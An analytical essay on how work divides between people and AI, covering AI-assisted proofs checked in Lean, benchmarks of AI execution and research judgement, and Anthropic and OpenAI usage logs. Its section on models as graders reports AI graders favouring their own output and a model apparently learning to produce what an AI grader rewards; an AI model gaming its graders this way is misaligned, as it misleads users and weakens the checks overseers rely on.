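A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song found a method that makes no random choices and whose running time grows in proportion to the size of the network, solving a problem that had been open for decades. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". The three researchers verified, simplified and clarified the work.

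The Cohen–Lenstra conjecture is about factorisation. Among ordinary whole numbers, 6 breaks into primes only as 2 × 3, but in a number system that includes √−5, it is also (1 + √−5) × (1 − √−5) (Harvard Gazette, *What it takes to solve math's toughest problems*, 2026). A class group measures how badly unique factorisation fails in such a system. In 1984, Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted that a certain part of the class group has an average size of exactly 2 across a large family of these systems. Cogentic proved one case of this prediction under the guidance of the number theorist Carlo Pagano (Radar Digital, *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture*, 2026).

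*谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Cogentic first improved a bound that had stood for 26 years and then proved that the average is finite. The team pushed it to find the exact value, and it did. Unusually, Pagano understood the proof well enough to extract its central idea only after this. He turned the idea into a general method and gave it to the agents, which used it to find a new proof of a 1971 theorem, the results of a second paper and a better bound for a related case.

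Licklider had expected people to form the hypotheses in a collaboration like this one, but here the first idea came from the machine, and Pagano saw how widely it could be applied. His contribution may have been worth several theorems, but nobody has tested whether the agents would have found the general method without him.

The Riemann hypothesis, posed in 1859, concerns how prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, began concentrated work on it with Claude on 6 October 2026 and had a proof of a more general version by 16 November, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that he steered the search towards certain approaches while Claude proposed and developed arguments. For example, Claude suggested how long to make a chain of operations called theta lifts,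 according to IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026). Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge as writing that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". His share of the decisions seems to have fallen over the six weeks.

Mathematicians had posed all three problems long before, so the results don't show whether machines can find good questions. There are small signs that they can. In August 2026 Anthropic staff asked Claude to attack the Riemann hypothesis, and it produced a weaker result about the same function that nobody had requested. Scientific American's *No, AI didn't just solve the thorniest problem in math* reports that Claude tried 650 ideas that failed, while the people supervising it did little beyond encouraging it. *A Low-Diameter Nash-Williams--Tutte Theorem* (2026) is another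 example. Its authors had proved a result about splitting a network into trees, and GPT-6 Astra suggested that a stronger version was true and how to approach it. The authors then built a substantially different proof.

Other papers from November 2026 used models of similar strength but divided the work differently again, so a model's capability doesn't determine the division by itself. For *Flows in High Degree Places* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 discovered the first version of the algorithm and the authors simplified it. For *Inapproximability of Euclidean Steiner Tree* (2026), people wrote the original proof and the model extended it on request.

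Seyoon Ragavan, a graduate student at MIT, solved a problem in quantum cryptography with the model GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra. Prabhanjan Ananth and Amit Sahai, professors in California, solved the same problem with the same model and submitted their paper on the same day as Ragavan. The Bengali-language outlet Bigganchinta reports that Ragavan let the model run for two hours at a time, checked its progress and redirected it when necessary. Ananth and Sahai used a system in which models criticised their own attempts. For this problem, then, automated criticism replaced a person's regular corrections. People still chose the problem, which came up at a workshop that Ragavan and Sahai both attended.

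### What computer-checked proof took over

Lean is a programming language for writing proofs so that a computer can check every step. Alpöge's proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could read. Two independent checking programs accepted it, one in about 28 minutes and the other in about 3. The communities that maintain Lean and Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, certified the proof the day after its release.

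People still had to make sure that the software was checking the right thing, because a flawless proof is useless if it proves the wrong statement or assumes its own conclusion. Mathlib already contained a definition of the Riemann hypothesis, and two comparison tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, about the limits of quantum computers, required more human checking. When the start-up Physical Superintelligence published an AI-produced proof in November 2026, a human reader had to confirm that the statement in Lean matched the published conjecture. One of the theorems also relied on other researchers' work that nobody had put into Lean, according to Infobae's *Una startup dice que una IA inédita de Anthropic resolvió un problema* (2026). Even so, comparing two statements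 takes far less work than checking the whole argument.

Human checking of proofs was never as reliable as a published theorem can make it look. Jordan Ellenberg and two colleagues posted a paper on the Cohen–Lenstra conjectures in 2012 and gave seminars about it. In 2013 a colleague noticed a faulty step, which the proof checker Lean would not have accepted. The three retracted the paper after trying for weeks to repair it, according to the Harvard Gazette.

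Lean can verify a proof but doesn't explain it, so mathematicians can now be certain of a proof before anyone understands it. James Maynard, a mathematician, was "super excited" about the Riemann proof but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that it came from AI, and noted that no human yet fully understands it, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Leaves Clay Institute Weighing* (2026). Michael Rubinstein has circulated a draft explanation for other mathematicians. Aaronson likewise accepts the proof of his conjecture without fully understanding it, UA.News' *AI at PSI helped solve an 18-year quantum computing problem* reports.

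Some mathematicians share the view of Peter Scholze, quoted in *End of Civilization News*, that "the goal of mathematical research is human understanding of mathematics". On that view, no machine can finish the job alone, because people have to understand the result. But a machine might still do the explaining. Aletheia 2 has already helped Pagano digest Cogentic's long proofs.

### The cost of checking

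The fields differ in how soon, and how cheaply, anyone can tell that an answer is right:

| Field | How people learn whether the answer was right | What happened to the human contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | The game ends, at no extra cost | Still measurable in 2005, close to nothing now |
| Forecasting | They wait for the event | A clear lead became a tie within about a year |
| Mathematics in Lean | A computer checks the proof, in minutes for the Riemann hypothesis | Moved towards choosing, steering and explaining |
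| Experimental science | They run experiments, which may take years | Still includes much of the testing |

When results are easy to check, machines get feedback as they work, and people can accept the results without repeating the work. DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus wrote proofs in Lean and used each error message in its next attempt, and people stepped in only at the end. It solved nine open Erdős problems for a few hundred dollars each, and the simplest version, a language model in a loop with Lean, could also solve all nine, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems*.

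Physics lacks such a shortcut, because even a correct calculation may not describe the world. Patel, in *Michael Nielsen*, gives the extreme case of Aristarchus, who proposed in the third century BC that the Earth orbits the sun. His proposal implied that the stars should appear to shift, but nobody measured that shift until 1838. If a machine produced a similar idea, there might be no quick way to show that it was right.

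But the difficulty of checking work only partly explains where machines caught up. Forecasters may wait months to learn whether they were right, yet the bots closed a 20-point gap in about a year. The spanning-tree paper's three authors verified the proof themselves. When checking is slow or done by people, machine work can take longer to be accepted, but machines can still become good at it.

### How far chess predicts other work

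Chess shows that a person can keep adding value for years after the machine has become the stronger player, and can later stop adding it. People who expect human–AI partnerships to last often cite freestyle chess, and those who expect them to end cite what came afterwards. But the eight years of partnership in chess are a poor guide to how long partnerships will last in other fields, given how quickly the professional forecasters lost their lead.

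Chess also leaves out much of what people do at work. Its rules fix the goal, so nobody has to decide what counts as winning. The engine has all the information about the position, whereas an employee may know about a client's worries or a colleague's mistake that no file records. Near-perfect play leads to a draw, which limits what a human partner can add, but there is no similar limit on how useful a report can be. People therefore have more room to contribute in open-ended work than in chess, at least until machines have the same information and learn what their users want.

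But professional chess survived the engines because spectators want to watch people compete. A firm that buys a market forecast usually has no such preference, and will stop paying for the human contribution once it no longer improves the forecast. Mathematics is in between, because engineers who use a theorem need only know that it is true, while Scholze and many of his colleagues want to know why.

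## Tests of AI working alone, on execution and on judgement

The proposal that machines supply throughput and people supply judgement assumes that machines master execution, which means producing work that someone else has specified, before judgement. Tests of AI working alone can check this assumption.

### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on real paid freelance projects. Human graders judged whether each result was at least as good as a professional's. In October 2025 the best agent met that standard on 2.5 per cent of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21 per cent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

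The low starting point is surprising next to results from GDPval, an OpenAI test with 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Margondai and colleagues report that professionals rated the best 2025 model's work as at least equal to an expert's on just under half of the tasks. Both tests compared AI output with human work in the same year, so the difference probably comes from the tasks. A whole freelance project may have more stages where an agent can go wrong than a GDPval task.

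At a success rate of 41.3 per cent, a client who delegated 100 such projects would get about 59 results below professional standard. The client would also have to identify those results, which graders do in the index.

### How long a task a model can finish

The best-known measure of execution is the time horizon, from the research nonprofit METR. It is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR has skilled people attempt software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, times them, and fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. The curve has roughly this form:

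chance of success = 1 ÷ [1 + (t ÷ H)ᵇ]

Here t is how long the task takes a person, H is the 50 per cent time horizon, and b sets how sharply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If H is 16 hours and b is 1, the model completes half of 16-hour tasks and 80 per cent of 4-hour tasks. It reaches 99 per cent only on tasks of about 10 minutes or less. Margondai and colleagues cite an estimate that the 80 per cent horizon is about a quarter of the 50 per cent horizon, which matches b = 1.

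A 16-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person 16 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at the horizon is an average across tasks, so an agent may reliably complete some tasks of that length and reliably fail others. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

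Margondai and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months.

The growth rate is more trustworthy than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), recalculated both while allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), other reasonable choices of curve shorten recent models' 50 per cent horizons by up to 35 per cent and lengthen their 80 per cent horizons by up to 100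 per cent. At those extremes, a 50 per cent horizon of 16 hours would fall to 10.4 hours, and an 80 per cent horizon of 4 hours would rise to 8 hours.

The measurements are weakest for the longest tasks, the range the best models have now reached. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) included 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but measured human times for only 5 of them and used estimates for the rest. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's tests in November. Newsroom America reports that the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and that some abilities were still growing exponentially.

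Increasing task length by the same factor doesn't increase difficulty by the same amount each time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

### The same kind of work inside a company

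METR's tasks are self-contained, and a program can score them. Most paid work depends on earlier conversations and knowledge of the project, so METR compares its human completion times to those of a new hire or an outside contractor. The agents it tested also did substantially worse when people judged the whole result than when a program scored it.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete the company's own research tasks without help:

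| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

If typical tasks in the two rows take 3 and 6 hours, METR's formula gives a rough 50 per cent horizon of 54 minutes in March and 2 hours 20 minutes in October. At that rate the horizon doubles about every five months, which is close to METR's pace but from a much lower level. The 80 per cent horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 17, although these figures are extrapolations to tasks much shorter than those in the table.

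In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam uses data like these to argue that METR's chart and the forecasts built on it greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. He also finds that OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon grew far more slowly than those forecasts predicted. His criticism is fair if readers take METR's horizon to mean the length of job a firm can hand over. But it doesn't show that METR's measurements are wrong for its own tasks, and the 50 per cent figures show rapid progress at OpenAI too.

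How well agents execute tasks also varies by the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve the company's models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) adds that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

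### Choosing experiments

Judgement is harder to test because researchers have to separate it from the work that follows. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) did this by dividing AI research between two agents. The model under test chose experiments and interpreted the results. A second model, the same in every run, wrote the code and ran the experiments. The eight tasks included selecting training data and adjusting a model to resist hostile prompts, and each run had up to 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 processor.

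Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same coding agent under the same limits. At least two attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard. The main measure is

compute multiplier = processor hours the expert needed ÷ processor hours the model needed to reach the same score

If the expert took 40 hours to reach a score and the model took 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a plausible range of 1.15 to 4.37. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. An average run cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with an expert, including the expert's pay.

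This took judgement, since the model had to decide what was worth trying, but people had already chosen the problem and how to score the answer. In a variant of four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and the scores, so the model had to build its own measure of progress. The multiplier for Claude Opus 5.0, an earlier model, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop could be due to chance. The experts the model was compared with had also seen their scores.

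The gain was also more in speed than in quality. The models' final scores relative to the experts' have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. None of the 540 final submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the research literature. But none of the experts' submissions did either, so this shows little about whether people would have been more inventive.

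The models were worse than people at deciding whether a result was real. Training the same system twice from different random starting points gives slightly different scores, so a small improvement may be luck. The strongest experts first measured this variation, then ignored any single improvement smaller than it. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result.

### Choosing between proposals

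In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested models' judgement about what to work on by asking which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 135 proposals and had ten researchers score them, discuss their disagreements in pairs and revise their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals for which one researcher was strongly confident and gave scores at least two points apart on a five-point scale.

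Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers' choices 60 per cent of the time, and the other models did no better than chance. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree 77 per cent of the time. A stricter comparison, using only the 50 pairs in which another researcher had scored both proposals, gives 83 per cent. In November 2026 Sarah Wang reran the test with three newer models. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

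Each proposal answered a question, such as how to anticipate a certain kind of attack. The instructions told both researchers and models not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models often did so anyway, which explains part of their failure. In 18 pairs, both proposals answered the same question. Fable 5 was right on 69 per cent of the 74 pairs with different questions, which implies that it got only about 4 of these 18 right. When Baig and colleagues removed the question from the 18 pairs, models improved by 17 percentage points. A better prompt might therefore close some of the gap.

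The 77 per cent figure also makes the human standard look more reliable than it is. Before discussion, and without selecting for confidence, researchers agreed with one another only 53 per cent of the time, about as often as they would by chance. Some disagreed because they had misread a proposal, and others because they had different beliefs about whether a technique would work. The remaining clear cases come from ten people, and each model's score has a margin of error of about ten points.

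### Why the two tests disagree

TasteVal seems to show that models have better research judgement than experts, while TASTE seems to show that most models have none. One reason for the difference is that TasteVal scores outcomes and TASTE scores agreement with experts. If a model chose an experiment that every expert thought foolish and it worked, the choice would score well on TasteVal. On TASTE, a model would lose points for disagreeing with the researchers even if its judgement was better than theirs.

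Reversing the order of two proposals in TASTE moved the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points, although the order has nothing to do with merit. It is therefore unlikely that the models did badly because their judgement was better than the researchers'. To find out who was right, someone would have to carry out both proposals in each pair and compare the results.

The tests also differ in how much a model can learn during the test. In TasteVal, it has up to 120 hours and sees the result of each experiment before choosing the next, while in TASTE it reads two proposals and answers. A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that the researchers in TASTE had about ten minutes per proposal, and that Fable 5 used little text to reason and could not search the web. Fable 5 did do better with more reasoning, scoring 48 per cent at its lowest effort setting and 60 per cent at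 its highest.

Other results suggest that the main divide is whether the goal comes with a measure of success. In August 2026 Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten measurable faults, such as deception and flattery, in small models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. This is strong evidence for machine judgement about methods, but people had already decided which faults mattered and how to measure them.

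Models did much worse when they had to decide what was worth measuring. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November update, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *rTaste* (2026) had models read a recent paper and propose small follow-up experiments. Most of the proposals were sound, but few opened a new direction.

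Machines are therefore already good at choosing the next step towards a goal that someone has defined and can score. They are weaker at deciding whether a result is real, which project deserves the effort and what counts as success. So machines do not always take over execution before judgement. A model can beat experts at choosing experiments while agents fail three-quarters of the tasks in one branch of programming.

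The weaker abilities may also improve more slowly, because models get less feedback on work that is hard to check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that progress has sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, and cautions that the speed-up may not extend to work that is harder to check. Newer models have so far done no better than older ones on TASTE, which fits that pattern.

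### Models as graders

Developers lack a measure of success for open-ended work, and models don't grade it reliably enough to provide one. Models share some mistakes, and individual models also have their own biases as graders.

The order effect in TASTE is easy to reduce by asking twice, with the options reversed, and averaging. Baig and colleagues did that, and most models still scored near chance, because averaging removes the bias but doesn't improve a model's judgement.

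A model used as a grader may also favour its own work. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that models such as GPT-4 scored their own summaries higher than other writers', even when people thought the summaries equally good. The better a model was at recognising its own writing, the stronger the bias. Newer models may behave differently. A firm can reduce the risk by using another company's model as the grader.

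A grader's biases matter more if the model doing the work learns what the grader rewards. The commentator Zvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thinks GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is one user's impression, but the mechanism is plausible.

Suppose a grader passes 90 per cent of good work and 20 per cent of bad work. The table shows how this grader would treat 100 pieces of work.

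| | Good work passed | Bad work passed | Bad share of what passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 of 100 are good | 37 | 12 | 24% |
| 80 of 100 are good | 72 | 4 | 5% |
| 80 are good, but half of the bad work fools the grader | 72 | 10 | 12% |

A mediocre grader becomes more useful as the work improves, because there is less bad work for it to let through. But if the model has learned to produce whatever the grader approves, much of that gain can be lost.

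Jaffe and Sherburn gave a model a more limited role as an auditor. It looked for submissions that had broken the rules to get a better score, for instance by training on data meant only for checking progress, and the researchers confirmed each case it flagged. Reviewing only flagged cases saves people a lot of reading, but it won't reveal violations the model misses.

### From a test score to a staffing decision

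A firm can try to offset a low success rate by running an agent several times. If each attempt at a project had an independent 41.3 per cent chance of success, three attempts would produce at least one good result 1 − 0.587³ = 80 per cent of the time. In practice the attempts are not independent. GPT-5 failed every attempt at about a third of METR's tasks near its time horizon, so retries could not have raised its success rate on tasks of that length above about two-thirds. Where the work has no score like TasteVal's, someone would also have to pick out the good result.

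High scores on general tests don't ensure that a model can do a particular job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's work. None met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees, although Fable 5.2 and Astra lead Epoch's index of general capability.

A model that beats an expert may still do better with the expert's help. Jaffe and Sherburn did not let their experts use AI to design experiments or interpret results, so TasteVal can't show whether an expert with Opus 5.5 would beat Opus 5.5 alone. The removal loss for that kind of work remains unknown.

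Even when the gap between a person and a machine is known, the choice between them depends on the stakes. The TASTE researchers spent about 20 minutes on each pair of proposals, which costs roughly $40 at the $119 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn assume for an expert. If 77 and 60 per cent are the right figures, and the researchers' choices are the better ones, a person picks the better proposal 17 more times in 100 than Fable 5 does. Paying the person is then worthwhile when the better option is worth at least $40 ÷ 0.17, or about $235, more than the other. A choice between two four-month research projects easily meets that threshold, but a choice between two subject lines for a routine email usually does not.

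## Usage records: how much people hand over and which decisions they keep

Tests of AI working alone show how much people could hand over to a model. Researchers can use AI companies' usage logs to see how much people do hand over. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published detailed studies of their own logs.

### Collaboration and delegation in chat

The longest series comes from the Anthropic Economic Index, a set of reports on how people use Claude. For its reports on November 2025 and February 2026, Anthropic sampled a million chats from a single week. A Claude model read each anonymised chat and assigned it to one of five types:

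| Type of chat | What the user does | Counts as |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | Assigns a task and gets the result with little back-and-forth | Delegation |
| Feedback loop | Hands over a task and gives feedback as needed | Delegation |
| Task iteration | Works through a task with Claude over several rounds | Collaboration |
| Learning | Asks for information or an explanation | Collaboration |
| Validation | Asks for feedback on their own work | Collaboration |

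These groups only loosely match the ordinary meanings of "collaborating" and "delegating". Someone who asks Claude to explain inflation counts as collaborating, although the two are not making anything together. Asking for an edited email and then for a more casual version counts as delegating, even though it is a short exchange about one piece of work.

| Date of the chats | Collaboration | Delegation | Directive chats alone |
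|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 56% | 41% | 27% |
| August 2025 | 47% | 49% | 39% |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% | 32% |

Anthropic's first report, in February 2025, classed 57 per cent of chats as collaboration and 43 per cent as delegation. Its January 2026 report, *Economic primitives* (Anthropic, 2026), put the shares at 56 and 41 per cent, with a few per cent of chats in neither group.

Delegation overtook collaboration for the first time in the August data. In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) suggested that better models might need fewer corrections, or that users might have learned to trust them with whole tasks. The change in programming work fits the first explanation. Between the first report and August, the share of chats about writing new code rose from 4.1 to 8.6 per cent, while the share about fixing errors fell from 16.1 to 13.3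 per cent.

Three months later, collaboration was again more common than delegation. Anthropic suggests that new features, such as creating files and remembering earlier chats, may have encouraged people to work alongside Claude. It still sees an underlying trend towards delegation, but a weaker one than the August figures indicated.

The dip between August and November may not have happened, because Anthropic used a newer model to label the November chats. When Appel and colleagues relabelled the August chats with an older model, the delegation share came out at 45 per cent, the same as in November, instead of 49. Anthropic describes such effects as modest, but the changes it is trying to measure are also modest. The rise in directive chats between January and August is better supported, since it was large and appeared with both labelling models.

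Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) took the November figures to mean that AI was mostly helping people do their jobs. But collaborative use led only narrowly, by 52 per cent to 45, and only 46 per cent of the chats were for work, with the rest personal or for coursework.

*Learning curves* (Anthropic, March 2026) found that collaboration had risen slightly again by February. This increase came from learning and validation chats, whereas the November increase had come mainly from task iteration. Personal use had also grown from 35 to 42 per cent of chats, with more questions about topics such as sports results and the weather. So part of the February rise probably reflects people asking Claude more questions, which is weak evidence that they are sharing more work with it.

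### Coding moves out of the chat window

The chat series also leaves out a growing part of the work. Programmers have been moving from the chat product to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and to the API (application programming interface), which developers use to connect Claude to their own software. Between August 2025 and February 2026, the share of computing and mathematical tasks fell by 18 per cent in chat and rose by 14 per cent in the API.

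This can hide a rise in delegation. Suppose people bring 1,000 tasks to chat, 400 of which are coding, and delegate 45 per cent of each kind. Half of the coding tasks then move to Claude Code, where people delegate all of them. The delegated share in chat is still 45 per cent, because people treat the remaining 800 tasks as before. But people now delegate 360 tasks in chat and 200 in Claude Code, or 56 per cent of the total. If the tasks that moved were the ones people already delegated most, the delegated share in chat would fall.

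Delegation made up 77 per cent of API use in August 2025 and about three-quarters in November, then dropped sharply by February. The kind of traffic had also changed, so the drop may not mean that businesses were turning to collaboration. Claude Code splits a job into many small API calls, and Anthropic's labelling model classifies each call as a separate task with one prompt and one response. A call from the middle of a long session may look like part of a conversation even if the user handed over the whole job at the start. This could explain some of the drop, though Anthropic has not shown how much.

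Meanwhile, Anthropic reports that two groups of tasks that run with little human input at least doubled their share of API use in three months. One was sales outreach, such as researching potential customers and drafting cold emails, and the other was monitoring markets and proposing trades.

A user can delegate a whole task without giving the model much to decide. Anthropic's example is a request to translate a paragraph into French. In November 2025, 64 per cent of API requests were directive, twice the share in chat, yet chat users gave Claude more autonomy on average. Many businesses were evidently handing over small, tightly specified jobs through the API.

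### The same output from a chat and from an agent

One way to work around these shifts is to compare the same kind of output in different products, as Anthropic did in its June 2026 report, *Cadences*. In chat or Cowork, an Anthropic agent for tasks beyond coding, the median conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth. The median Claude Code session that produced one contained a single human prompt.

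A Claude model also rated, from 1 to 5, how much each conversation left to Claude's judgement. Claude Code scored higher for 26 of 31 kinds of output, by an average of 0.37 points. About two-thirds of this difference came from people delegating more of the same tasks, and the rest from people using Claude Code for different tasks.

A difference of 0.37 points is small compared with a fall from 13 rounds to one, so the number of exchanges may be a poor guide to who makes the decisions. One user can specify the subject, audience, length and tone of an article in a single prompt, while another gives them one at a time while objecting to drafts. The second user needs more rounds but may not make many more decisions.

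Stronger models explain only part of the difference. Claude Code users chose Opus, then Anthropic's most capable class of model, in 54 per cent of sessions, compared with 10 per cent in chat and Cowork. Even among conversations that used the mid-range Sonnet, Claude Code scored 0.26 points higher. This fits Autor and Manyika's argument that design affects how people and machines divide the work. However, people may choose Claude Code because they already want to hand over a task, so the product may not have changed their behaviour.

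*Cadences* also has the best evidence in these records that people continue to collaborate with AI on valuable work. In chat and Cowork, work conversations about tasks from the best-paid third of occupations had 1.53 times as many user turns as those from the lowest-paid third, and Claude wrote 1.34 times as much per turn. Anthropic concludes that this looks more like AI supporting workers than displacing them, since users did not contribute less when Claude wrote more. But users took about a quarter fewer turns per page of output on the higher-paid tasks (1 ÷ 1.34 = 0.75).

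### How far agents have replaced chat at OpenAI and elsewhere

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) compares Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and office work, with ChatGPT by counting output tokens, the short pieces of text that a model generates. The table covers people who used either product in the 28 days to 11 June 2026.

| | Users who used Codex | Codex's share of output tokens |
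|---|---|---|
| Individuals | Under 1% | 16.5% |
| Organisations | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| OpenAI staff | Almost all | 99.8% |

The token shares overstate how many people have switched, because agents generate far more text than chatbots and a few heavy users can account for most of the total. If ten employees each generate one page in ChatGPT and one of them also generates 17 pages in Codex, Codex accounts for 17 of 27 pages, or 63 per cent, even though only one of the ten uses it. In the actual data, among engineers in outside organisations, Codex produced 88.3 per cent of all output tokens but only 26.8 per cent of the average engineer's. For legal staff, the figures were 17.6 and 1.9 per cent.

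OpenAI's own staff are the only group in which nearly everyone has switched to Codex. In January 2026 its legal and recruiting teams hardly used it. By early April Codex produced about 20 per cent of their output tokens, and about 75 per cent within another month. OpenAI was running training sessions at the time, and its staff have no usage limits.

Johnston and colleagues treat OpenAI as a preview of what other workplaces may look like once there are few obstacles to using agents. They also point out that organisations with the same model use it very differently, which suggests that access to files, management support and arrangements for review matter as well as the model's ability. OpenAI's use in the second half of 2025 looked much like that of outside organisations in mid-2026, so other firms may be less than a year behind, though few of them have as strong a reason to use Codex as OpenAI,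 which sells it.

Agents that work for minutes or hours let a person start another job without waiting for the first to finish. In the week before 11 June, 67.4 per cent of organisational users and 63.9 per cent of individual users never had two agents working at once, and most of the others never had more than two. At OpenAI, 10.7 per cent of users ran only one agent at a time, and 28.6 per cent had five or more running together at some point. The median OpenAI employee's agents ran for a total of 2.5 hours on 11 June. For the top 1 per cent of employees, the total was about 71 hours or more, equivalent to roughly three agents working around the clock.

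People are also handing over bigger tasks. Johnston and colleagues had a model read users' prompts and estimate how long each task would take an experienced person without AI. In December 2025, 2.1 per cent of individual Codex users sent at least one request estimated at eight hours or more. By May 2026 the share was 25.6 per cent, a nearly tenfold increase since the start of 2026.

Some of that increase could come from people sending more requests. If one request in 100 is for an eight-hour task, someone who sends 10 requests a month has a 10 per cent chance of sending at least one, and someone who sends 30 has a 26 per cent chance. But if the mix of requests had stayed the same and all users were alike, they would have needed to send about 14 times as many requests to produce the whole rise, so users probably also became more ambitious. The estimates come from a 0.1 per cent sample of individuals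 who had agreed to let OpenAI train on their data, and they measure what people asked for, whether or not Codex completed it.

Some users kept working with the agent after handing over a large task. They were more than twice as likely to ask for over an hour's work in the first prompt of a thread as in the fourth. Johnston and colleagues think people assign the broadest part of the job first and then ask for narrower refinements. These later requests build on a draft that the agent made without the user.

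Some users also write down their decisions for reuse. A Codex "skill" is a set of stored instructions for a recurring task, such as a team's rules for drawing charts. The share of weekly users who used a skill rose from 5.4 per cent on 1 March to 26.6 per cent on 11 June, and reached 96.2 per cent among OpenAI staff. Many used skills that OpenAI supplied, but custom skills were among the fastest-growing. Custom skills are a small-scale example of what Agrawal and colleagues describe, in which people can leave the process once they have put their preferences into a rule. A manager who writes the charting rules once influences every later chart made with them, but a log of those sessions would not show the manager's contribution.

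### Planning and execution decisions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A Claude model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and credited each one to the user or to Claude. On average, people made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions, such as what to do and what counts as done, and about 20 per cent of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write.

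This is close to the proposal that machines produce while people judge, although Claude made almost a third of the planning decisions. The figures are averages over seven months, so they don't show whether people's share of the planning is rising or falling.

A person's share of all decisions depends on the mix of planning and execution decisions. If a user makes 70 per cent of planning decisions and 20 per cent of execution decisions, then in a job with 10 planning and 30 execution decisions they make 7 + 6 = 13 of 40, or about a third. With 90 execution decisions instead of 30, they make 7 + 18 = 25 of 100, or a quarter. As people assign longer tasks, their overall share can therefore fall towards 20 per cent even if their share of planning decisions stays the same.

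A typical session had about four turns, each made up of a prompt and the work that followed. Claude took about ten actions per turn, such as reading a file or running a command, and wrote an average of 2,400 words. It took about eight actions per turn when users made over 80 per cent of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made over 80 per cent of the planning decisions.

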